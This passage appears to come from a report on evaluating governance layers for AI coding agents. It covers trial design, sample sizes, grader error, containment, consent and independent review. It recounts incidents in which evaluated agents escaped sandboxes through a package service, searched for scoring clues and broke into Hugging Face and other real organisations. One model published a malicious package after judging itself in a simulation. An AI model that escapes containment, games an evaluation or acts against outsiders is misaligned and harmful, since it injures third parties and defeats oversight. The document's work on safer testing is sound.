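The two modes are equally safe in this example, and the shares match the published ones exactly only because the pipeline flags more harmless sessions in auto mode. That is plausible, because Claude works for longer without interruption in auto mode, and a longer session has more actions that might set off a false alarm. The error could equally be in the other direction. Anthropic does not publish how many sessions it graded or what share of each mode's sessions the pipeline flagged. With those shares, and a random sample of unflagged sessions, readers could estimate the actual rates.

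Users' reasons for choosing a mode could also bias the comparison, because auto mode was not yet the default. A developer about to work on a live database might choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. On Anthropic's severity scale from 0 to 10, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, the threshold for serious harm. If more of the sessions where such damage was possible were in manual mode, more of the serious harm would occur in that mode, even if approval prompts were just as effective as the classifier. An analyst can adjust for differences that the logs record, such as access to live systems, but not for a developer's unrecorded reasons for being careful.

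Anthropic's claim that auto mode users ship about 25 per cent more code changes has the same weakness, because people who adopted auto mode early may already have been the heaviest users.

A company can avoid self-selection without forcing anyone to use a mode by assigning the default setting at random and letting users change it. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it could have kept the old default for a randomly chosen 5 per cent of users for a month. An intention-to-treat analysis would then compare all users by the default they received, including those who switched, because excluding them would bring self-selection back.

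### Randomising people in a realistic system

Microsoft has shown that it is practical to randomise skilled staff in a realistic system. Bono and colleagues recruited 162 identity administrators, who decide which employees can log in to which systems and under what conditions. The administrators worked in Entra, Microsoft's real administration software, with simulated data for a small organisation. The researchers randomly assigned 79 of them to receive suggestions from an AI agent and 83 to work without it. Everyone did the same four tasks, such as finding missing security rules and planning the rollout of a new one.

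The group with the agent scored 2.66 out of 4 on average, 48 per cent higher than the control group's 1.80. The agent saved an estimated 43 per cent of the time at equal accuracy. On the hardest task, finding missing rules, even people with the agent did badly, scoring 0.46 out of 1 compared with 0.15 without it.

The trial tested an assistant, not a governance layer. Participants could only read the system's settings, so neither they nor the agent could do damage. The participants were freelancers paid for speed and accuracy, and Bono and colleagues caution that they may not represent in-house staff. Still, the design would be easy to adapt to test a governance layer. Every participant would get the same agent, with permission to change a test copy of the system. The layer would block actions for half of the participants, and the researchers would plant a few harmful actions in both groups.

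Randomisation left the Microsoft groups somewhat uneven in experience. Twenty people in the control group had one to three years' experience, compared with eight in the group with the agent. Bono and colleagues adjusted for experience on the one task where it made a significant difference. A small trial can avoid most of this problem by sorting people by experience and randomising within each level.

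Randomised trials also matter because people misjudge how such tools affect their speed. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks. The developers expected AI tools to cut their time by 24 per cent, but the tools made them 19 per cent slower. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had cut their time by 20 per cent. A survey of the shop's developers would be just as unreliable for finding out whether the layer slows them down.

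### How many sessions a study needs

Suppose 0.2 per cent of sessions involve serious harm, and the organisation wants to know whether the layer halves that to 0.1 per cent. For each group, it needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With z₁ = 1.96, the study has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. With z₂ = 0.84, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if the fall is real (its power). Then

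n = 7.85 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 23,500 sessions per group

About 47 of the sessions without the layer and 24 of those with it would be harmful, so the conclusion would depend on roughly 70 harmful sessions out of 47,000.

The formula assumes that the sessions are independent, but one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. A developer who works on the live database every day has more chances of a serious accident than one who edits web pages. If the study randomises by user and each user contributes m sessions, it has to multiply the sample by

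design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two sessions of the same user. With 50 sessions per user and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 3.45 and the study needs about 81,000 sessions per group, or 1,620 users.

| Unit of randomisation | Sessions per unit | Assumed correlation | Sessions per group | Units per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 1 | none | 23,500 | 23,500 |
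| User | 50 | 0.01 | 35,000 | 700 |
| User | 50 | 0.05 | 81,000 | 1,620 |
| Team | 500 | 0.02 | 258,000 | 516 |

A correlation of 0.05 is fairly high for such a rare event. It implies that the rate of harm varies between users with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, five times the average rate, so a few users would cause most of the harm. In shadow mode, the organisation can estimate the correlation from its own logs.

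Running the study for longer is a poor substitute for adding users. At ρ = 0.05, 50 sessions from one user are worth about 14 independent sessions and 200 are worth about 18, with an upper limit of 20 however long the study lasts.

The required sample size grows further when people don't use the layer. In a trial of two AI note-taking tools with 238 doctors at UCLA, which Lobentanzer also reviews, doctors used their assigned tool in only about 30 to 34 per cent of visits. If developers kept the layer on in only a third of the sessions assigned to it, an intention-to-treat analysis would show a fall from 0.2 to about 0.167 per cent. Detecting that fall would take about 259,000 sessions per group, even if the sessions were independent. An organisation may still want this diluted estimate, because it measures the layer's effect when people are free to switch it off.

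Few organisations can run a study of this size alone. Microsoft's 162 participants, with 50 sessions each, would supply about 4,000 sessions per group, or a twentieth of the 81,000. Several companies could run the same trial and combine their results. A single company can instead count a carefully chosen substitute for serious harm that occurs more often.

### Near misses and lesser harm

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies limit incidents to uninstructed actions, and they treat actions caused by an attacker's hidden text as instructed. A study using these definitions would not count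 blocked prompt injections in a layer's favor, so it should count prompt injection cases separately.

Counting recorded near misses would make the group with the layer look more dangerous than the control group. A layer that blocks the deletion of orders_old records a near miss, whereas without the layer the same command either causes an incident or goes unnoticed. To make the counts comparable, the study should run the layer in shadow mode for the control group and have the same reviewers judge the actions in both groups.

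Even then, the number of harmful proposals mostly measures the agent, because the layer blocks a proposal only after the agent has made it. A better substitute is lesser harm that took effect, such as an overwritten file that someone had to restore. If 2 per cent of sessions include such harm and the layer halves it, a study needs about 2,300 independent sessions per group. With 50 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.05 between sessions from the same user, it needs about 8,000 sessions, or 160 users, per group.

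Lesser harm can stand in for serious harm only if the layer reduces both in similar proportions. A layer might catch careless file edits but miss credential theft. Anthropic reports that auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it tested, which is mildly encouraging, but those figures come from the flagged sessions. An evaluator should report the share of sessions at or above each of several severity levels, because an average score would treat ten overwritten scratch files as equal to one serious leak.

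Planted tests need even fewer people, because the evaluator decides how often the harmful event occurs. A trial needs about 100 people per group, each shown one planted command, to detect a rise in reviewers' catch rate from 14 to 30 per cent. However, it measures only how well people review prompts, not how much harm the organisation suffers.

### Errors by model graders

Nobody can read 162,000 sessions, so large studies use a language model to find the harmful ones. When harm is rare, a grader that seems accurate can hide most of the effect. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless ones. The study would then observe

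without the layer: 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8% = 1.18%

with the layer: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9% = 1.09%

Harm has fallen by half, but the measured rate has fallen by less than a tenth. Detecting this difference would take about 222,000 independent sessions per group instead of 23,500. People can correct this by checking every session that the grader marks as harmful. If they remove all the false alarms, the study needs about 26,000 sessions per group, and people read about 600 marked sessions in total. People and the grader should judge harm by the same written standard, and people should also read a sample of the unmarked sessions to estimate how many harmful ones the grader misses.

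Grading errors that differ between the groups are more serious, because a larger sample doesn't reduce them. Transcripts from the group with the layer may contain refusals, and a grader might take a refusal to mean that the session ended safely. The evaluator should remove refusals before grading where possible, and compare the grader's errors in the two groups.

Human graders also need training. In NIST's (2025) pilot evaluation of chatbots, annotators found a guardrail violation in 185 of 630 definite judgements (29 per cent) before calibration, and in 49 of 267 (18 per cent) after it. A different mix of dialogues may explain some of the fall. But if graders changed their standard this much between the early and late months of a study, a before-and-after comparison could show a false improvement.

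### NIST's ARIA programme as a template

A study that includes replayed cases, red-teaming and real use produces dozens of measures, so the people who decide on the layer need a summary. NIST's ARIA programme offers a template. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested these in three scenarios and at three levels: fixed prompts, red-teaming and field use. Annotators then labelled the dialogues, and testers filled in questionnaires.

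NIST combines the answers in a measurement tree. Single questions are the leaves, related questions share a branch, and each branch has a summary score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. This structure, also described in *Branching Out* (2025), lets readers trace a high score back to its evidence. In NIST's example of a meal-planning application, the scores were 6.30 for fixed prompts, 3.39 for red-teaming and 2.80 for field use. The overall score was 6.30. In all three published examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three level scores.

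Taking the highest score makes sense for a governance layer because it keeps months of use without incident from cancelling out a successful attack. For the shop, the fixed-prompt branch would include the results of replayed cases, the red-team branch success rates for each channel, and the field branch harm, false blocks and delay. Before seeing the results, someone should decide how many points a two-second delay is worth compared with a missed deletion. Otherwise, they could adjust the scale to suit the results.

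In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of such an evaluation. The method still needs considerable work before it suits agents that act. Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems* reported in 2024 that the programme's announced scope included AI agents, but the pilot accepted only text-based dialogue systems, according to NIST's *ARIA Application Teams Orientation*. A guardrail violation in the pilot meant that an application released or withheld the wrong information. For an agent, the evaluator also needs to know which permissions it had, what it changed, who approved the change, and whether anyone could undo it.

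The pilot report also leaves measuring uncertainty for later, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 3.39 differs meaningfully from one of 2.80. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed for operational use, oversight or certification, so an organisation that borrows the method has to set its own standard for approving a layer. NIST has since drafted a four-stage evaluation method called TEVV-Athlon, which UMBC (2026) describes as adaptable to agentic systems.

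### When the model changes

A trial may take months, and the agent's supplier may release a new model before it ends. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, give reason to doubt that results carry over from one model to another. They wrote an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters, including rules on which decisions an agent must not make alone. They tested several models on simulated healthcare administration, with and without this procedure at the start of the agent's instructions. In the table, prior authorisation means asking an insurer to approve a treatment, and utilisation management is the insurer's side of that work.

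| Model | Prior authorisation tasks passed, without → with the procedure | Change in average utilisation management score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% → 40% | +0.085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% → 28% | +0.006 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% → 32% | −0.248 |

An organisation that tested the procedure only on Opus would expect it to help GPT-5.6 Sol as well, and one that tested Gemini only on prior authorisation would miss the harm to its other work. However, each figure comes from only 25 tasks with one attempt each, so the 16-point gain for Opus is a net gain of four tasks. On utilisation management, Gemini did worse with the procedure on 13 tasks and better on five. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Johnson and Naimi call their findings exploratory.

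They also report that an early gain in a third kind of work, care management, disappeared when they tested the full set of tasks. The early gain, from two to four of six tasks, came from Opus. The later failure they cite came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed six of 24 tasks without the procedure and two with it. Their chart shows Opus rising from 40 to 56 per cent on the full set, so the change of model may explain the reversal as well as the larger sample does.

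The procedure only gives the agent instructions, and Johnson and Naimi did not test enforced rules or human approval. The effect of a layer that blocks actions from outside the model should depend less on whether the model follows instructions. It still depends on how the model reacts to a refusal and how often it proposes harmful actions.

If the model changes during a trial, both groups should therefore switch on the same day, and the evaluator should estimate the effect separately for each model. These estimates will be less precise because each uses only part of the data. After the trial, the small group that stays in shadow mode provides a comparison for later models. It will be too small to measure rare harm directly, so the evaluator should also repeat the replayed cases and planted tests.

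A safer model can make the same layer less worthwhile. Suppose a layer cuts the number of sessions with serious harm from 200 to 100 in every 100,000. If the next model causes serious harm in 20 sessions per 100,000 and the layer still halves that, it prevents ten harmful sessions instead of 100, while developers face about as many false blocks as before. Confirming the smaller benefit would take about 235,000 independent sessions per group.

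## Safety, consent and independence in a live test

Randomised trials and red-teaming need working tools and network access to be realistic, but these connect the agent to customers, suppliers and strangers who never agreed to take part. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents under evaluation had acted against real outsiders.

### Three tests that reached outsiders

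All three organisations were testing how well AI models can hack, and they switched off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. None was testing a governance layer, but a control group in shadow mode also runs without one. First-hand accounts come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the UK institute, AISI.

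| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Scale | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs reviewed | 122 runs |
| Actions against outsiders | Break-in at Hugging Face and use of other services | Break-ins at three organisations, in six runs | 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 runs |
| How the evaluator found out | Security alert eight days after the break-in began | Review of old transcripts, about three months after the earliest of the six runs | Unusual network traffic |

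OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet connection. The sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents used the service as a message board and then to get out of their sandboxes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They conclude that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the evaluation scored their work.

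Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A governance layer can also make a task impossible by blocking the only way to finish it, and the agent may then search for a way round the block. An evaluator should therefore check that every test task has a permitted solution, and accept "I can't do this" as a proper way to finish.

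In Anthropic's tests, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular, the outside company running the environment, had left access open through a misunderstanding with Anthropic. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In a fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In a sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

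Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a pilot of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including at least one such run. The true count is also higher than six. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in sessions its first review had omitted. The paper also describes press reports that Google's Gemini accessed three real organisations in May, again in an evaluation by Irregular with unintended internet access.

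AISI deliberately left internet access on to measure what the models could do at their best, The Record reports. In the most serious case, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over a real person who maintained an open-source project. The maintainer rejected the agent's code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, Scientific American reports. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

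AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet and found such actions in 8 per cent of its runs. Anthropic found a far lower share, but it counted only break-ins, so the two figures aren't comparable.

### Keeping the test contained

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident. But blocking an agent's own connection doesn't isolate it if it can reach another machine that is online. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside evaluators to run hacking tests without internet access by default, and to verify that access is blocked before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox and try them, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

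The shop can also run a simpler check. It sets up a server outside the test environment, and a script inside tries to contact it by every available route, including the package service, the mail system and the database. If any message arrives, the test doesn't start. The shop should repeat the check after every configuration change.

Isolation makes the test less realistic because an agent without the internet can't install a missing library or look up an error message. It may fail at tasks it would normally finish, and so never propose the action that the governance layer was supposed to check. Frozen copies of packages and websites restore some of this access, but they don't include new material from real attackers.

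Another option is to let the agent act but simulate the effects. A test mail server can accept every message and deliver it only to the evaluator. The planted commands in Anthropic's approval experiment were similarly harmless because the software changed only the text on the screen. The drawback is that simulated actions have no further consequences. A fake software registry would have recorded that Mythos 5 published a package, but not that a security company's scanner would install it and leak the company's credentials.

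Realistic simulations can also make real systems harder to recognise. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 reasoned early in its run that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. An evaluator shouldn't rely on the agent to tell which systems are real.

A list of permitted targets deals with this directly. Anthropic now wants prompts to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because such claims can be false, as happened in Anthropic's own tests. Instructions alone aren't enough, since some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on. A network gateway that the agent can't change should therefore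 enforce the list. It also helps to give fictional companies web addresses ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that no real company can register them.

A fixed list prevents the red team from using any route that nobody thought of when writing the list. The log of refused connections partly makes up for this by showing where the agent tried to go, but not what would have happened there.

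No single environment can be both fully realistic and fully safe, so the shop should probably use two. The red team attacks a sealed copy of the system, filled with invented customers. The comparison of ordinary work runs on the live system, where the agents keep the permissions they already had. In both groups, the shop should still block a few irreversible actions, such as deleting the live orders table. The study then can't measure how much the layer reduces the most serious damage, but shadow mode can still record how often the layer would have stopped those actions.

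The control group can also keep every other protection, because a trial of a governance layer needs only that layer to differ between the groups. OpenAI ran its evaluation without its usual system prompt, automatic reviewer or monitoring. In later experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary in its technical report, the usual prompt and harness made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks.

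### People who can stop a run

OpenAI had several chances to stop its evaluations before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again the next day.

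Better detection would have helped, although the alert of 27 June did reach people and they let the run continue. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but wasn't using it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the software using what it had learned from the incident.

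A test plan should therefore name the people who can stop a run without asking anyone, list the events that require them to stop it, and say who must approve a restart. OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Half an hour is a long time for an agent, since 15 systems ran Mythos 5's package in about an hour. It seems safer for software to stop the run first and a person to decide whether to restart it. Anthropic does this with a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

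Stopping a run early leaves its outcome unknown. Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts, of which 20 succeed and the safety monitor stops another 30. The success rate without the monitor could be anywhere from 4 per cent (if all 30 would have failed) to 10 per cent (if all 30 would have succeeded). The evaluator should report both limits and shouldn't credit the governance layer with stopping those 30 attempts.

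### When to end the whole study

The study also needs rules for when to stop entirely. Some events, such as an action that reaches an outsider or a failed isolation check, should stop it the first time they happen. It can resume only after someone has found and fixed the cause.

A growing difference in harm between the groups is harder to handle. If the layer clearly works, it is wrong to keep withholding it from the control group. But finding that out during the study means checking the results repeatedly, which makes a false positive more likely. An evaluator who tests for a difference at the 5 per cent level five times during a study has about a 14 per cent chance of finding one when there is none.

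A common remedy is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks, such as a p-value below 0.001, and keep the usual 5 per cent level for the end. Halfway through the earlier example of 47,000 independent sessions, the shop would expect about 24 harmful sessions without the layer and 12 with it. The study would continue under this rule, because stopping would require a split of about 29 to 7. If the harm is serious, the shop may find this rule too strict. It can choose a looser one, provided it does so before seeing any results and enlarges the study to compensate.

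### Notice to the people affected

Hugging Face itself detected the attack. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, and it announced the connection the next day.

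An evaluator can't rely on complaints to find incidents, because victims may not know they were affected. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Anthropic had begun its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day and contacted the organisations on 27 July.

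To give notice quickly, the evaluator needs to arrange beforehand for a record of every outside address the agents contact, kept where the agents can't alter it, and for a person to make the calls. A gateway can also add a label and a contact address to the test's outgoing traffic, so that a stranger who sees something odd knows whom to ask. This makes the test only slightly less realistic, because the gateway adds the label after the request has left the agent, though an outside service may treat labelled traffic differently.

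### Consent, concealment and scores

A study of human oversight has to conceal something, because reviewers who knew which requests were planted would catch them all. Anthropic hid the subject of its approval experiment from the testers, but an employer can usually conceal less. It can tell reviewers that some requests over the coming months will be planted, that missing one causes no damage, and who will see the results, without revealing the timing or content of those requests. The warning may make people more careful for a while, so it should come well before the first planted request.

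After the measurement ends, the evaluator should tell each participant which requests were planted and what gave them away, and let them withdraw their data. Colleagues talk, so it makes sense to finish testing a whole team before debriefing anyone in it. However, the software should reveal the test as soon as a participant starts trying to repair the apparent damage. Otherwise, a developer who realises they have just approved the deletion of the orders table may spend the evening trying to restore it.

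An employer can require staff to use a governance layer, like any other tool, but staff should be able to decline to take part in a study of their own mistakes. Because an employee may not feel free to refuse their manager, someone outside the line of management should recruit participants and keep the list of those who decline. People who decline continue their normal work and see no planted requests.

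Reviewers who refuse to take part can bias the result. Suppose 70 per cent of reviewers take part and catch 20 per cent of the planted requests, while the 30 per cent who refused would have caught 5 per cent. The rate for the whole staff is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5 per cent. The evaluator can't observe how many requests the refusers would have caught, but should report how many people refused so that readers can judge how large the bias might be.

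Individual scores are nearly meaningless when each person sees only a few planted requests, though managers will probably want to see them. If a reviewer catches 14 per cent of planted requests on average, the chance of catching none out of five is 0.86⁵, or 47 per cent. A reviewer who catches 28 per cent still has a 19 per cent chance of catching none. Scores that affect pay or promotion would also lead people to refuse anything doubtful and warn one another about the tests. It is better for managers to see only team results, and for the evaluator to delete the link between names and answers after the debriefing.

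The study can also affect the privacy of people who never see a planted request. Labelling real traffic means reading developers' conversations with the agent, which may contain personal remarks or customers' details. The evaluator should remove names before labelling where possible, and tell staff beforehand that someone may read their sessions.

### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some tests of this kind. Article 60 applies to real-world tests of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the tests take place outside an official regulatory sandbox and before the system goes on the market or into service. Annex III includes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or monitor employees' performance. The shop's coding agent isn't on the list. A bank that tests a governance layer around a new lending agent would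 probably have to comply, and so might an employer whose new AI system scores individual reviewers.

Under Article 60, the provider must:

- submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval (30 days without an answer count as approval where national law permits this)
- register the test
- finish within six months, or within twelve if it notifies the authority and explains the extension
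- have qualified people oversee the test
- make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions
- report serious incidents, and then fix the problem at once or suspend the test until it has, or else end it

The rule on reversal affects the design most. A bank can reverse a loan refusal if someone reviews it in time, but it can't recall an email that reveals a customer's debts. Testers should therefore hold the agent's emails for a while before sending them, or send them only to test accounts.

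Article 61 requires participants' informed consent before the test. They must be told its nature and objectives, its conditions and expected length, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. They must also be told that they can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. The provider must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. These requirements seem hard to reconcile with hiding the whole purpose of a study, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Keeping secret which requests are planted is easier to defend if participants know that the study measures how well people review an agent's work.

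According to National Law Review, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter of the Act, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A provider should ask the national authority how these two articles apply in the meantime, since it needs the authority's approval anyway.

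### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

A company that sells a governance layer benefits from a good test result, and so does a manager who has already bought one. Outside evaluators reduce this conflict of interest only if they have enough freedom. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their account of the Hugging Face attack describes the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

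Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access from OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and agreed to seven questions, including one it had asked to add. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators couldn't run that model themselves. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards now work.

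OpenAI also selected the transcripts they read. To check the selection, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. An evaluator of the shop's layer could likewise draw 100 of the agents' changes at random from the database's audit log and ask for the session in which each was made. If the shop can supply all 100, the share of changes whose sessions are missing is unlikely to exceed 3 per cent.

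The investigators had too much text to read without AI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Where possible, an evaluator should use a grader and an agent from different developers.

According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a fuller investigation might take weeks or months and would need deep access. Most organisations will settle for less, so they should focus on the contract. The evaluator should receive the same fee whatever the result, and should choose the attacks after the developer has frozen the version under test. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs wrote their own attacks on Claude Code, but Anthropic commissioned both tests and published the figures. A stronger contract would let the evaluator publish any result after a set delay for repairs. It would also limit redactions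 to personal data, trade secrets and working attack text, and require each redaction to be marked.

Both companies have since promised closer scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, though the Associated Press describes it as self-policing.

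An embedded evaluator could see an alert like the one of 27 June when it arrives, instead of reading about it two months later. But evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for access and may grow reluctant to criticise it. How useful the commitments are will depend on whether the evaluators can see logs the company has not selected, stop a run and publish without permission, and on who can dismiss them.

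### What a report must state

Even an independent test is of little use if readers can't tell what it tested.

| Subject | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, layer, harness, prompts and permissions, with dates | Error rates for one version may not apply to the next |
| Denominators | The number of people, sessions, actions and attempts behind every percentage | The same successes give different rates per attempt and per submission |
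| Exclusions | Which sessions or people the analysis left out, and why | Anthropic's first review omitted the sessions that contained its fourth incident |
| Failed attempts | Attacks that failed, runs that crashed or that the monitor stopped, and people who refused or withdrew | A list of successes alone can't give a rate |
| Changes | Every update to the product or the rules during the study | A pooled figure may describe no version that ever existed |
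| Safety | Any effect on outsiders, when the evaluator noticed it and whom it told | Others can avoid the same fault |
| Terms | Who paid, chose the attacks, selected the data and could redact the text | Readers can judge what the evaluator was free to find |

The evaluator should write down the planned measures and exclusions before the study starts, deposit a dated copy with someone outside the organisation, and mark every later departure from the plan. Developers may also change the product during the study, because they naturally want to fix a fault as soon as they hear of it. If the layer misses 20 of 100 harmful actions before a repair and 5 of 100 after it, the combined miss rate of 12.5 per cent is wrong for both versions. The report should give the two results separately. Alternatively, the developer should delay the repair until the study ends, unless the fault is putting people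 at risk.
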